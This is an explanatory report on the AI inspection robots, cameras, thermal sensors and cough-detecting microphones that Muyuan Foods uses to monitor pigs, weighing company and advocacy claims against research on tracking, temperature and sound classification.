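# AI robots that monitor pigs at Muyuan, China's biggest pork producer

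## The report, the company and the farms

Muyuan Foods, a company from Henan province in central China, is the world's largest pork producer. In its pig houses, cameras, microphones and temperature sensors collect readings automatically, and software analyses them for signs of disease. Inspection robots, which patrol the pens on wheels or an overhead rail, carry some of these devices. This kind of monitoring is called precision livestock farming. Muyuan presents it as good for the animals as well as for production. Animal advocates doubt this, partly because a pig without disease can still have poor welfare.

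### The November 2026 report

The animal advocacy group Species Unite published Sascha Camilli's article about the system, *AI robots will be in charge of animal welfare*, on 23 November 2026. According to Camilli's summary, AI-powered robots are monitoring millions of pigs in China, their maker calls them "senior veterinarians", and an advocate who saw the system says it tracks health but not welfare. According to the headline, the robots are at China's biggest pork producer, which is Muyuan.

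According to the headline, the robots are about to take charge of animal welfare, but the summary describes them as already at work, and only on health. If the advocate is right that the system doesn't measure welfare, then it can hardly manage welfare, and the headline is wrong or at best ironic.

The summary omits the advocate's name and the place and date of the viewing, which limits the statement's value as evidence. A person who spent a day in a working pig house, with access to the alarm records, could judge the system far better than one who watched a sales demonstration. Muyuan Foods (2026) announced that it would present its smart pig farming products that month at EuroTier, a livestock trade fair in Hanover running from 10 to 13 November. Nothing ties the advocate to the fair, but someone who "saw the system" may not have visited a farm.

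It is also unclear who makes the robots. Muyuan itself is the most likely maker, because a company manager says in *Smart pig farms boost pork quality, production* (Shi and Peng, 2024) that it developed its own inspection, feeding and climate-control systems. But other Chinese firms build similar machines. China Daily describes rail-mounted inspection robots from iFLYHG Technology, which works with the speech-recognition company iFlytek, but does not indicate that Muyuan buys them.

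The phrase "senior veterinarians" may come from a Chinese business story published in June, Eastmoney's *智能兽医走进全球最大养猪场* (2026). In it, Niu Min, Muyuan's chief veterinarian, said that it takes five years to train a competent vet and at least ten to train a senior one with expert ability. Niu's comments accompanied a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, to develop a large language model for pig farming, an AI model trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. The link to Camilli's phrase is a guess, but if it is correct, the comparison with a senior vet originally applied to the program that gives advice, such as recommending a treatment, and not to the robots that photograph the pigs.

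### Health, welfare and monitoring

The advocate's statement depends on the difference between two words that farm companies often use together. An animal is healthy if it is free of disease and injury and its body functions normally. A pig that eats and walks normally, breathes without coughing and has no fever is, for most practical purposes, healthy.

Animal welfare is how well an animal's life goes for the animal. It includes the animal's health, what it feels, and whether it can behave as it is motivated to. Pigs root and explore, and a sow about to give birth tries to build a nest. A pig on a bare floor with nothing to root in may pass every veterinary check and still be bored or frustrated for most of its life. *PLF for Dummies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with a person who has plenty of food and is protected from the cold, but never sees the sun or a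 friend. That person would count as healthy but be miserable.

The phrase "health but not welfare" is not quite right as written, because health is part of welfare. Pneumonia hurts, so detecting it early matters to the pig. A charitable reading is that the system records nothing about welfare beyond health, a claim that can be tested.

Muyuan's president, Gao Tong, describes the same technology differently. *How pork giant Muyuan Group deploys AI* (Lim, 2026) reports that Gao, speaking at a conference in Beijing in September 2026, named animal health and welfare among the most significant uses of AI in the company. He said that its devices collect body temperature, feeding data and "even data about the behaviours" of the pigs. A record of how pigs move and lie could be used to monitor health or welfare, since a pig that lies still all afternoon may be feverish or may have nothing to do. But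 the benefits Gao listed for the animals were earlier detection of illness, fewer deaths and less use of antibiotics, which all concern health.

The system is an example of precision livestock farming, the automatic and continuous monitoring of farm animals with sensors and software. Typically, a program compares a sensor's reading with what is normal and alerts the farmer if something is off. One person can then look after thousands of animals without ever examining most of them. The definition is not limited to disease, so whether a system monitors only health or something wider depends on what its builders chose to measure. Payne (2026), in *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms*, reports on technology that can detect pain in farm animals, and on critics who worry that it will do more to prop up intensive farming than to improve it.

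### Muyuan and its buildings

Muyuan was founded in 1992 and is based in Nanyang, in southwestern Henan. It operates in 223 counties and districts across 25 provinces and works at every stage of the trade, from making feed to selling meat, according to PorciNews' *Muyuan Foods advances innovation in China's swine industry*. It sold 77.98 million pigs in 2025, according to Eastmoney. Chinese slaughterhouses killed 719.73 million pigs that year, according to China Daily, so Muyuan supplied about 11 percent of the total.

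A company of this size has strong reasons to replace human inspection. Muyuan had 133,642 employees at the end of 2024, or one for about every 580 pigs it sold in 2025, and they include slaughterhouse and office staff who don't monitor live pigs. Food Ingredients First reports that revenue fell 22.3 percent in the first half of 2026, to 59.41 billion yuan (8.84 billion dollars), mainly because pig prices had dropped. Muyuan received an average of 10.4 yuan per kilogram over those months, while its cost of production was about 11.7 yuan in June. *High-tech Hog Companies Enjoy Dip in Feed Prices* (2025) gives the slaughter weight of pigs in China as about 120 kilograms, so on these figures the company lost around 150 yuan on each one. Muyuan lists smart farming technology and animal health management among its ways to reduce the cost further. The company is also expanding abroad. Bloomberg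 (2026) reported in February that its share listing in Hong Kong had raised 10.7 billion Hong Kong dollars (1.4 billion US dollars), of which about 60 percent was to go to international development and supply chains, targeting Southeast Asia.

Most coverage of the technology concerns two sites in Henan where Muyuan keeps pigs in multi-storey buildings. The older is at Neixiang, a county under Nanyang. *Chinese hog producer Muyuan Foods building 'world's largest' pig farm* (Hoey, 2020) reports that construction began in March 2020 and the first building opened that September. The finished complex has 21 six-storey buildings. It covers about 187 hectares and combines a feed mill, pig houses and a slaughterhouse, according to eFeedLink's *Muyuan's smart pig farm in Henan, China* (2025). In the same article, the deputy general manager, Yuan Hebin, puts the gain in land use over single-storey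 houses at 4.3 times. Shi and Peng report that the complex buys around 600,000 tons of grain a year and pipes fermented manure to 6,000 hectares of surrounding farmland.

The other site is a breeding centre in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. It has 13 multi-storey buildings and covers almost exactly the same area, according to Xinhua's *A glimpse of pig-breeding center in China's Zhengzhou* (2026). *技術革新で新たな養豚モデルを構築 中国河南省鄭州市* (2026), from the state news agency's Japanese service, mentions feed and meat plants on the site, a facility for safely disposing of carcasses and waste, and lifts for moving pigs between floors. *돈사 24시간 순찰 로봇...中 정저우 스마트 양돈 '혁신'* (2026), from the agency's Korean service, reports that inspection robots monitor the pigs' health around the clock and are among some 56,000 smart devices on the site. All of this comes from company staff and from visits that the company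 hosted, so it is reasonable evidence that the machines exist and are running, but poor evidence of how well they work.

Zhengzhou also shows how far Muyuan's breeding departs from ordinary practice. Pig breeders usually keep a small elite herd that produces grandparents, which produce parents, which produce the pigs that people eat. Muyuan selects its breeding animals from the pigs it raises for slaughter, so it doesn't need the costly elite herd or the two levels in between. A pig in one of its finishing pens may therefore be a candidate for breeding, which gives the company another reason to measure pigs individually.

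### From birth to slaughter

A sow is pregnant for about 114 days. Shortly before giving birth, or farrowing, she moves to a farrowing pen, where she nurses the litter for three or four weeks. Workers then separate the piglets from her and she returns to the breeding area, so she can produce a little over two litters a year. The piglets spend several weeks in a nursery, a warm room for newly weaned animals, then move to finishing pens, where they stay until they reach slaughter weight at about six months.

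Many farms specialise in one of these stages and truck the pigs from site to site, but Muyuan's large complexes keep all the stages in one place. According to AgriNews (2021), the Neixiang project raises pigs from birth to slaughter weight on a single site, with 5,000 sows in each building. Another company's 26-storey farm, also in central China, does the same. Farm Policy News' *A Closer Look at China's Pork Production* (2023), quoting the *New York Times*, reports that industrial lifts carry sows to the upper floors and that each floor works as a self-contained farm, with separate areas for pregnant sows, farrowing and the later stages.

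Pigs change so much between stages that a camera or alarm threshold that suits one stage may be useless in the next. A newborn piglet weighs little more than a kilogram and is most at risk from cold and from being crushed by its mother. Newly weaned piglets tend to lose their appetite and get diarrhoea. Finishing pigs are a hundred times heavier than newborns and live in groups, where coughs spread.

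### African swine fever and the sealed building

African swine fever is a viral disease that kills most of the pigs it infects and has no cure. It does not infect people. It reached China in 2018 and spread across the country, and a farm that found the virus risked losing its whole herd. The virus travels in live pigs and pork and on trucks, boots, clothing and feed, so any delivery or visitor could bring it onto a farm.

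The outbreak changed how large companies build farms. AgriNews reports that they built the new multi-storey farms because land is scarce in China and they wanted remote sites with no other pigs nearby and no endemic disease. Building in such places is expensive, so the companies keep pigs on six to twelve floors to fit more on each site. The farms also enforce strict rules on people, vehicles and supplies.

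Muyuan went further and tried to clean the air. In *AI在河南丨大模型赋能，"养殖专家"随时在线*, a story in the province's official newspaper, Li and Li (2026) trace the company's turn to automation to 2018, when it set out to give its pig houses a "protective mask" to keep the virus out. At Neixiang, incoming air passes through up to four layers of filters. Yuan, speaking to Shi and Peng, compared the filtered air to that in an intensive care unit. Yuan also said that the filters effectively prevent African swine fever. This is a company's claim about its own buildings. Air is only one of the routes by which the virus spreads, and probably a minor one over any distance, so if the farms have stayed free of the virus, the filters can be at most part of the reason.

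Filtered pig houses are closed buildings, and the thousands of pigs inside give off heat, moisture and ammonia. If the fans stop or run at the wrong rate, the animals can overheat or suffocate. Li and Li write that Muyuan had several failures while developing the houses, and that two errors in the climate-control settings alone cost the company 12 billion yuan, about a fifth of its revenue for the first half of 2026. Management told staff to protect the researchers and forbade anyone to bring up past mistakes. Li and Li do not say how many pigs died.

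Sealing the building created much of the demand for sensors. A building that depends on fans needs constant measurement of temperature, humidity and air flow. And because every person who walks in may carry the virus, a machine that stays inside and does the daily round is attractive however well or badly it detects sick pigs. Early detection is also more valuable in a sealed six-floor building, because a virus has difficulty getting in but can then reach far more animals than on a traditional farm.

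### How many pigs the robots watch

Eight days after Camilli's story, HERBIVORE CLUB (2026) gave a much more specific number in *AI Could Make Animal Exploitation Even Harder to End*. It wrote that more than 3 million pigs were "reportedly" living in 30 Muyuan buildings, around 100,000 in each, with AI-powered robots monitoring their health. Shi and Peng had used the same figure of 100,000 two years earlier for the buildings at Neixiang, but as the number of pigs each building could produce in a year.

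Yearly output and the number of animals present at one time are different quantities, and for pigs they differ by a factor of about two. The link between them is simple:

average number present = yearly output × years that each animal spends inside

A pig slaughtered at six months spends half a year in the building, so a building that produces 100,000 pigs a year holds an average of 50,000 growing pigs. The 5,000 sows bring the total to about 55,000, and pigs that die before slaughter add a little more. If the building only fattened pigs born elsewhere, each would stay for perhaps four months, and the number present would be closer to 33,000.

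The figure of 100,000 pigs per building fits annual output better than the number of growing pigs held at one time. If a Neixiang building held 100,000 at once, it would produce 200,000 a year, and the 21 buildings together would produce 4.2 million. But Hoey reported in 2020 that the plan was for about 2.1 million a year, or 100,000 per building, and Yuan's estimate for 2024, in eFeedLink, was over 1.7 million. All 74 large pig farms in Neixiang county produced 3.5 million between them that year. Producing 200,000 pigs from 5,000 sows would also require 40 slaughter pigs per sow per year, about twice what the company's plans implied.

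| | 100,000 as yearly output | 100,000 as pigs present |
|---|---|---|
| Growing pigs in one building at a time | about 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly output of one building | 100,000 | about 200,000 |
| Yearly output of the 21 Neixiang buildings | 2.1 million | about 4.2 million |
| Slaughter pigs per sow per year, with 5,000 sows | 20 | 40 |

The evidence clearly favours 100,000 as the yearly output of each Neixiang building. The later figure most likely arose because someone mistook pigs produced per year for pigs housed at one time. If so, the 30 buildings would hold about 1.5 million growing pigs, not 3 million. Some doubt remains because it is unclear which buildings these are. Neixiang has 21 and Zhengzhou has 13, a total of 34, and Muyuan may have newer and larger ones elsewhere.

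Camilli's looser phrase, "millions of pigs", is still plausible if it refers to the company as a whole. Sales of 78 million a year imply that about 39 million growing pigs are alive on Muyuan's farms on an average day, so the robots would need to cover only a small part of the herd to monitor millions. Neixiang alone would not be enough, since at the 2024 rate of production it holds fewer than a million. The share of the herd housed with inspection robots is not known. Li and Li report that the company's smart equipment is in use on more than 1,000 of its farms, but they count feeders and climate controllers as well as robots, and a pig with an automatic feeder is not necessarily monitored by a robot.

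## How the robots see pigs and take their temperature

Muyuan has said more publicly about what its inspection robots are for than about how they are built. In the chairman's message of its 2024 sustainability report, Muyuan Foods (2025) wrote that training an excellent vet may take five or ten years, or longer, and in the next sentence that the robots work around the clock, "observing pig diseases in real-time", so that staff can intervene early. Muyuan was therefore mentioning its robots alongside vets more than a year before Niu Min made a similar remark about the language model, so the nickname "senior veterinarians" may have referred to the robots from the start.

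The robots are one of several sources of Muyuan's data. Hu Yiyong, who heads the company's digital department, listed them for Li and Li alongside climate controllers, automatic feeders and a separate device that monitors coughing. A staff member at the Zhengzhou breeding centre also distinguished "smart patrol" from "smart measurement" when speaking to Xinhua. The body temperatures that Gao Tong says Muyuan collects could therefore come from a robot, a fixed camera or an ear tag.

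According to Lim, Gao also said that the farms have more than 3.3 million smart devices, which collect over 2 billion pieces of data a day. Muyuan has about 39 million growing pigs at a time, so that is about one device for every 12 pigs and 50 readings per pig per day. Many of the readings must concern air, feed or equipment, so the total doesn't show that Muyuan measures each pig continuously.

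It is unclear whether Muyuan's robots roll along the floor or hang from a rail, whether they carry thermal cameras, and how often they pass each pen. The machines that other Chinese companies and universities build for the same job are the best guide.

### Wheels, rails and patrols

Nongxin Digital Intelligence Technology, a firm in Jiangsu province, makes a four-wheeled robot that drives along the aisle between rows of stalls. According to China Daily's *AI tech modernizes pig farm operations* (2026), it collects data on the pigs' behaviour, physical signs of disease, and food and water consumption, as well as air temperature and humidity. The consumption figures probably come from meters on the feeders and drinkers, since a camera in the aisle can't measure how much water the pigs drink. The robot uploads its data to a platform where software analyses them and sends instructions to the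 feeders and climate controls.

Other robots hang from an overhead rail, which keeps them clear of manure and gates. Their cameras look down on the pigs, which hide each other less from above, but every room needs its own track. The design is common enough in China to have an industry standard. South China Agricultural University's *2025 年度广东省科学技术奖公示表*, a notice for a provincial science award, lists the standard alongside patents for a rail-mounted health inspection robot and a mobile device for taking pigs' temperature. The trade publication AgroSpectrum Asia describes rail robots that count animals, estimate their weight and assess their temperature.

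The robots differ more in how they move than in which sensors they carry. *Intelligent inspection method for farm based on machine vision* (Zhan and Qiu, 2026), a patent application from a Suzhou firm, describes a wheeled robot with a video recorder and a thermal imager. The robot in *Pig-ear detection from the thermal infrared image based on improved YOLOv8n* has a lifting device that raises and lowers its sensors. On patrol, such a robot would slow down or stop at each pen, film the pigs, take thermal images of the same scene and sample the air.

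A patrolling camera is cheaper than a camera over every pen, but it misses most of what happens. A robot that divides its time equally among 20 pens sees each one for at most 5 percent of the day. That may be enough to find a pig with a fever that lasts for days, but it is a poor way to catch a fight, a fall, or a sow lying down on a piglet.

The machines are fairly cheap. Zhou (2024) reports in *Smart pig farming helps bring home the bacon* that Beijing Focused Loong Technology had sold over 6,000 farming robots for 200 million yuan, or about 33,000 yuan (4,600 dollars) each. The total includes some machines that don't inspect pigs. For comparison, Muyuan's average employee earned 125,300 yuan in 2024.

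| | Muyuan's robots | Similar Chinese robots |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | Around the clock | Up to 24 hours a day |
| Movement | Unclear | Wheels or overhead rail |
| Watching for signs of disease | Yes, according to the company | Yes, according to the makers |
| Thermal camera | Unclear, though Muyuan collects body temperatures somehow | On some models |
| Counting and weighing pigs | Unclear | On some models |

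### Finding a pig and keeping track of it

*Dynamic coupling analysis of group-housed pig behaviors and pigsty environmental factors* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the image processing in a system that uses a fixed camera. The researchers built the system, called PIG-Net, and installed it on a farm in Shandong province. Between August and December 2024, they filmed 30 fattening pigs, aged 60 to 160 days, with an ordinary surveillance camera. One of the researchers works for a subsidiary of Wens, another large Chinese livestock company.

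PIG-Net begins by finding the pigs in each frame. People first draw rectangles around the pigs in thousands of images and label each pig's posture, and a neural network learns to do the same. Given a new frame, the network produces rectangles of its own, each with a label and a confidence score. The usual test of a rectangle is how well it matches the one that a person drew:

overlap = area that both rectangles share ÷ total area that they cover together

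A detection typically counts as correct if the label is right and the overlap is at least one half.

Pigs are harder to detect when they crowd together. Detectors often mark the same animal twice, so the software normally discards one of any two rectangles that overlap heavily. When two pigs lie pressed together, the software may discard the rectangle around one of them. A pig at the bottom of a heap may show only an ear or part of its back, which leaves the network little to recognise.

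The next step is to match each pig in one frame to the same pig in the next. Zhang and colleagues used ByteTrack, a standard tracking algorithm. It gives each pig a number and uses the pig's recent movement to predict where it will be in the next frame. It then pairs the predictions with the new rectangles so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It matches the confident detections first, then tries to match the leftover pigs with the doubtful ones, because a doubtful rectangle is often a real pig partly hidden by another. If a pig stays out of sight for too long, the algorithm deletes its number.

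The pigs in a fattening pen are hard to tell apart because they are usually the same age, size and colour. ByteTrack relies on position, so if two pigs meet, lie down together and get up again, it can easily swap their numbers. The swap doesn't correct itself, so from then on a sick pig's record may show the movements of its healthy neighbour.

Zhang and colleagues scored the tracking in three ways. One of them counts every kind of mistake together:

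tracking accuracy = 1 − (missed pigs + false pigs + swapped numbers) ÷ pigs actually present

PIG-Net scored 88.6 percent, or about 11 mistakes for every 100 times a pig appeared in a frame. It scored 90.7 percent for how consistently each pig kept its own number. An ordinary detector with the same tracking algorithm scored 87.9 percent on that second measure, so redesigning the network added less than three points.

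PIG-Net scored much lower on the third measure, at 66.2 percent. This measure is the square root of the product of detection accuracy and association accuracy, where association means linking the same pig across frames. If detection accuracy were 80 percent, association accuracy would be only about 55 percent. The score is lower partly because the measure also depends on how closely the rectangles fit the pigs, which matters little to a farmer. Still, the lower score is a reason not to treat 90.7 percent as proof that the system can follow a pig all day.

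The study gives daily records for six individual pigs over eight days. ByteTrack can't recognise a pig that returns after a long absence, so records that long need another way to identify each pig, such as paint marks or manual correction.

A robot has a harder job, because it leaves the pen and comes back later, when every pig may have moved. In Zhan and Qiu's design, the software compares each pig's appearance with those already on file, first roughly and then using finer features that a neural network extracts. If nothing matches, it treats the pig as a new animal. A pig that has rolled in manure since the last patrol could therefore get a new number and lose its temperature history. The application lists similar coats, poor light and overlapping bodies as weaknesses of earlier systems, but it only describes a design and is not evidence that the design overcomes them.

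### Reading a pig's posture

PIG-Net sorts pigs into four postures: standing, sitting like a dog, lying on the side and lying on the belly. In the results below, precision is the share of pigs given a posture label that were labeled correctly, and recall is the share of pigs in a posture that the system correctly identified.

| Posture | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 99.2% | 99.1% |
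| Dog-sitting | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Lying on the side | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| Lying on the belly | 90.4% | 95.5% |

PIG-Net's overall score, which combines precision and recall across the four postures, is reported as 93.5 percent, though the study's scores for the individual postures average 92.6 percent. The model is excellent at detecting whether a pig is up but less reliable at identifying how it is lying. Lying postures matter for health because a pig that is cold or in pain may lie differently from one that is comfortable.

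Correct posture labels are also not enough to diagnose illness. The six pigs typically spent 40 to 60 percent of the day on their sides and another 14 to 25 percent on their bellies, so a pig that is lying down is usually just resting. If a healthy pig lies down for three-quarters of the day and a robot passes it at six random times, the chance of finding it lying down every time is 0.75⁶, or about 18 percent. A fixed camera can track a pig all day and detect that it has been lying down for two hours longer than usual. A robot would need many more visits to detect that change, or would have to rely on a different sign of illness.

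Zhang and colleagues found that pigs also lay down more and moved less when the air in the pig house was hot and humid. The strength of the link is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives correlations of 0.65 to 0.76, while its discussion gives 0.28 to 0.57. Software that treats extra lying as a sign of disease has to allow for temperature and humidity, or it may flag many healthy pigs on hot days.

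### Counting and weighing

Counting tolerates mistakes better than the other uses of these images. The total stays the same if the software swaps two pigs' numbers, and the farm already knows roughly how many pigs each pen should hold. Miscounts usually happen because some pigs are hidden behind others or because the camera moves and the software counts pigs at the edge of the view twice. Comparing totals from several frames removes many of these errors.

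Weighing pigs by camera is harder. The software outlines each pig, measures its length, width and, with a depth camera, its height, then converts these measurements into kilograms using a formula learned from pigs weighed on a scale. Small measurement errors grow in the conversion because, for pigs of the same shape, weight rises with the cube of length. A 3 percent error in length becomes an error of about 9 percent in weight, or 10 kilograms for a 110-kilogram pig.

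According to Zhou, a team at Harbin Engineering University began developing this method by photographing two crocodile models of different sizes with a 3D camera. The software identified the bigger one, but its weight estimates were far off. In trials on pig farms from 2017, the estimate for the same pig also changed depending on whether it was standing or lying down. In 2020 the team and Focused Loong produced a robot called Farm Watcher, which the developers say can count the pigs in a pen and weigh each one at a glance. Zhou gives no error rate.

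A finishing pig gains a little under a kilogram a day, so one that stops growing because it is ill falls only a few kilograms behind in the first days of illness. That is too little to detect if a single reading can be off by 10 kilograms. Averaging many readings helps if the errors are random, but unless the system can reliably identify each pig, it gives only the average for the pen. Camera weights are therefore more useful for deciding when to send a pen to slaughter than for spotting a sick pig early.

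### Individuals or pens

Muyuan's software appears to analyse pigs in groups. Niu Min told Eastmoney that staff can select a unit of a farm or a batch number and send its data to the AI. According to the same article, this cut the time for a health check on a batch of about 600 pigs from 20 minutes to seconds. Twenty minutes allows only two seconds per pig, so the old check must have been a review of records rather than an examination of the animals. Staff can also photograph a pen with their phones and ask the program for a diagnosis, which would be less useful if the robots already supplied a good picture of every pig.

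Similar systems also tend to focus on whole pens rather than individual pigs. When the pigs in a pen eat less for three days in a row, Nongxin's software has their temperatures rechecked. PIG-Net tracks individual pigs on the farm's own computer, but its charts show the farmer how many pigs in a pen are standing, sitting or lying.

Group data can reveal a disease that affects many animals at once, but it is poorly suited to finding one lame pig among 30, because the other 29 keep the average normal. Muyuan's breeding method gives it a reason to measure some pigs individually, but ear tags and scales could do that without a robot. The evidence so far suggests that Muyuan monitors batches and pens. It may also track individual pigs, but this is unproven.

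### How a thermal camera measures temperature

Fever is a more direct sign of disease than posture, and a thermal camera can look for it without anyone touching the pig. All objects give off infrared radiation, and they give off more of it as they get warmer:

radiation per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴

Here T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), σ is a physical constant, and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the surface radiates. Clean skin has an emissivity of about 0.98. The camera measures the radiation that reaches each pixel, and the software calculates the temperature from it.

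The calculation requires the correct emissivity. It also requires the temperature of the surroundings, because skin reflects a little of their radiation. Suppose a pig's skin is 35°C in a 20°C room, and dirt has lowered the skin's emissivity to 0.93 while the software still assumes 0.98. The camera will read about 34.3°C. A healthy pig's internal temperature is about 39°C and a fever raises it by one or two degrees, so an error of 0.7 degrees could hide much of a mild fever.

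Even a perfect reading would give only the skin temperature. Heat reaches the skin through the blood, and a pig's body controls how much blood flows there. In a warm room it sends more blood to the ears to lose heat, so a healthy pig's ears become hot. At the start of a fever it holds blood back from the skin to warm itself up, so the ears can turn cooler just as the pig is becoming ill.

The part of the body that the camera measures therefore matters. Ears are large and easy to find, but their temperature varies a great deal with the room's. The skin around the eye follows internal temperature more closely, but it is tiny and often out of view. If a thermal camera's image is 160 pixels wide and covers an angle of 50 degrees, each pixel covers a spot about 12 millimetres across at two metres, which is larger than the corner of a pig's eye. At four metres the spot is twice as wide. A pixel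 that falls half on an ear at 35°C and half on a floor at 20°C gives a reading of about 28°C.

Wet skin reads cold because evaporation cools it, a common problem in pig houses with sprinklers. Where dried manure covers the skin, the camera measures the manure instead. Readings from cheap thermal cameras also drift as the camera or the room warms up. *畜禽养殖疾病诊断智能传感技术研究进展* (Li Qifeng and colleagues, 2021) compares ways to take animals' temperature. It rates infrared less accurate than sensors that animals wear or carry under the skin, and lists aim, distance and surrounding temperature as the main things that disturb infrared readings. Infrared was easier to install, however, and worn or implanted sensors can slip and cause stress.

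Software can avoid some of these errors by comparing each pig with its neighbours. If a warm room or a drift in the camera's calibration raises every reading by half a degree, a pig that is a full degree hotter than the others still stands out. But the comparison fails when most of the pen has a fever, which is what a farm most needs to notice.

### What the temperature studies measured

Much of the published work is about finding the right patch of skin. *Pig-ear detection*, for example, used 3,000 infrared images of 50 pigs. It reports 97.0 percent precision and 98.1 percent recall at 131 frames per second. Software can therefore find ears easily, at least in images like these. The scores don't show whether ear temperature reveals a fever.

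Other researchers have tried to improve the images. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-based temperature detection for group-raised pigs via thermal images*, trained a neural network to sharpen coarse thermal images before measuring individual pigs in a group. Sharper edges help to separate an ear from the floor, but the network estimates the added detail, and no software can recover a temperature that the camera never measured. Cuan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic body temperature detection of group-housed piglets*, combined thermal images with ordinary ones. This makes sense because piglets are small and huddle together, and an ordinary camera shows outlines that a thermal camera blurs.

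Zhan and Qiu's patent application shows how a system can appear accurate without detecting fever. To train the software, people label the pigs in thermal images as normal or abnormal based on the temperature displayed. The software therefore learns to match the thermal camera's readings. If a wet pig with a fever looks cool in the image, people will label it "normal", and the software will be marked correct for classifying it as normal too.

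A small error in degrees can mislead too, depending on what the researchers compared the camera with. A study might report an R² of 0.96, meaning that the system's readings account for 96% of the variation in the reference readings, and a mean absolute error of 0.1 degrees, meaning that they are off by 0.1 degrees on average. That is accurate enough to detect most fevers if the reference was a rectal thermometer. But if the reference was a surface reading that a person took from the same pig, the result shows only that the machine can take surface readings in place of a person.

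If the errors follow a bell curve, the two figures imply that the reference temperatures had a standard deviation of about 0.6 degrees. That is larger than one would expect for the internal temperature of healthy pigs of the same age. Either the sample included sick pigs or pigs of different ages, or the reference was skin temperature, which varies more.

### Performance on a new farm

The most important test for any of these systems is external validation, a trial on animals and farms other than those used to build it. PIG-Net has not had such a trial. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it mainly on images of the same 30 pigs, plus 637 images from a public collection.

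The way they prepared the images probably raised the scores further. They took every fifth frame of video and kept only the sharper half, so the test contained few of the blurred pictures that dust, darkness and movement produce. They then brightened, rotated and mirrored the 1,783 originals to make 14,264 images, eight versions of each. The description suggests they split the images into training and test sets only after this step. If they did so at random, almost every test image had another version of the same picture in the training set.

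The test images may not have been very crowded either. The team labelled 4,849 pigs, fewer than three for each original image, although the pen can hold 30. Either most of the images showed only a few pigs or many pigs went unlabelled. The 93.5 percent score from this test is best read as an upper limit on how PIG-Net would score at a new farm, and it is unknown how much lower the score there would be.

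On another farm, the system should still find most standing pigs, because they look much the same everywhere. It would probably do worse on lying postures, which were already its weak point, because they are distinguished by fine details of outline that change with the camera angle and the light. Tracking would probably suffer most in crowded pens. Piglets and sows would be new to the system, since its own farm supplied only fattening pigs. Temperature methods would also have to account for the building's climate, which changes the relation between skin and internal temperature. A formula developed in a room at 20°C may produce false fever readings for many pigs in a room at 30°C.

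Muyuan is better placed than most companies to deal with this. It builds many similar pig houses, controls their climate and owns all the data, so it can train its software in buildings much like those where it will be used. Cameras also work more easily in a filtered house with steady temperature and light than in an old barn with open sides. These advantages would be smaller on the farms of other producers, with whom Muyuan plans to share its pig-farming model, and in the heat of Southeast Asia.

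## How microphones detect coughing

A microphone can pick up a cough in the dark or from a pig hidden behind others, while a thermal camera needs a clear view of the right patch of skin. One inexpensive microphone can also cover hundreds of animals. According to *Precision livestock farming* (2026), researchers worked between 2002 and 2008 on detecting pig coughs automatically, and the Belgian company SoundTalks was set up in 2011 to sell the technology.

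### Why farms count coughs

Coughing is a reflex that clears irritants from the airways. In pigs it is often a sign of porcine respiratory disease complex, in which several viruses and bacteria infect the lungs together. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Pig Coughs and Their Association with Respiratory Diseases* names two main causes worldwide. One is the virus behind porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS), which infects immune cells in the lungs and also makes sows lose their litters. The other is *Mycoplasma hyopneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes a long-lasting cough. Swine influenza is another common cause.

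A single cough is weak evidence of disease, because a healthy pig may cough after inhaling dust or ammonia. A rising rate across a group is stronger evidence, because coughing increases over several days as an infection spreads. Chance also affects the total for a large group proportionally less than the count for one pig. If each pig coughs 2.4 times a day on average and the coughs are independent, one pig's daily count typically varies by about 65 percent, but the total for 300 pigs varies by only about 4 percent. Real totals vary more, because coughs come in bouts and the air in the room changes.

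Even a clear rise in the group's coughing rate may have a cause other than infection. *Early detection of health and welfare compromises through automated detection* (Matthews, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes cases in which coughing increased after workers moved piglets, when the building's temperature changed, and when the ventilation had problems.

### Turning sound into numbers

*Significance of having a large sound dataset for pig cough classification* (Upadhyaya, Berckmans and colleagues, 2024) describes how a SoundTalks classifier works. Microphones hang two metres above the floor and measure the sound 22,050 times a second. The software then examines sound events just under a second long, which is enough to contain a cough.

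The software divides each sound event into 48 overlapping slices, each about 46 milliseconds long and starting 20 milliseconds after the previous one. It then calculates each slice's spectrum, which is how much energy the sound has at each frequency. A squeal has much of its energy at high frequencies and lasts longer than a cough, which is a short burst spread over a wide range of frequencies. Fans produce a steady, low hum, so the software ignores everything below 50 hertz.

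Next, the software groups the frequencies into 128 bands on the mel scale, which researchers developed to match how people perceive pitch. A common version of the formula is:

mels = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + frequency in hertz ÷ 700)

The mel scale represents low frequencies in more detail. The range from 500 to 1,000 hertz spans 393 mels, while the range from 5,000 to 5,500 hertz spans only 95. If the bands are equally wide in mels, about four times as many fall in the lower range. A scale based on human hearing may not be ideal for pig coughs, but it works well in practice and greatly reduces the amount of data. Each event becomes a grid of 48 by 128 numbers, in effect a small picture of the sound.

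Many systems compress the spectrum further, into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. The software takes the logarithm of the energy in each mel band and measures how closely the resulting curve matches a series of waves:

coefficient n = sum over all bands k of log(energy in band k) × cos(π × n × (k − ½) ÷ number of bands)

The first few coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, such as whether the energy is mostly at low or high frequencies. Later ones describe finer ripples, and the software usually discards most of them. Zhao, Li and colleagues used 39 values per slice in *DNN-HMM based acoustic model for continuous pig cough sound recognition*. In such systems, these are usually 13 coefficients, how fast each is changing, and how fast that rate is changing. A cough resembles a hard consonant more than a vowel, and Li Qifeng and colleagues recommend these coefficients for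 coughs because they represent consonants well.

### Telling a cough from a clang

The last step is to classify each event as a cough or something else. As in the camera systems, a neural network learns to do this from examples that people have labelled. Upadhyaya and colleagues started with a network that others had trained on ordinary photographs, then retrained it on pictures of sound. Several people labelled each event, and the team periodically checked their labels.

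Detecting coughs is hard because every pig house sounds different. Fans, feeders, room size and the age of the pigs all affect the recording. The team measured this effect using more than a million labelled events from 14 farms in Europe and the United States. They trained a separate model on each farm's recordings and tested it on all 14. The score, which combines precision and recall, was on average more than 27 percentage points lower on farms that a model had not been trained on.

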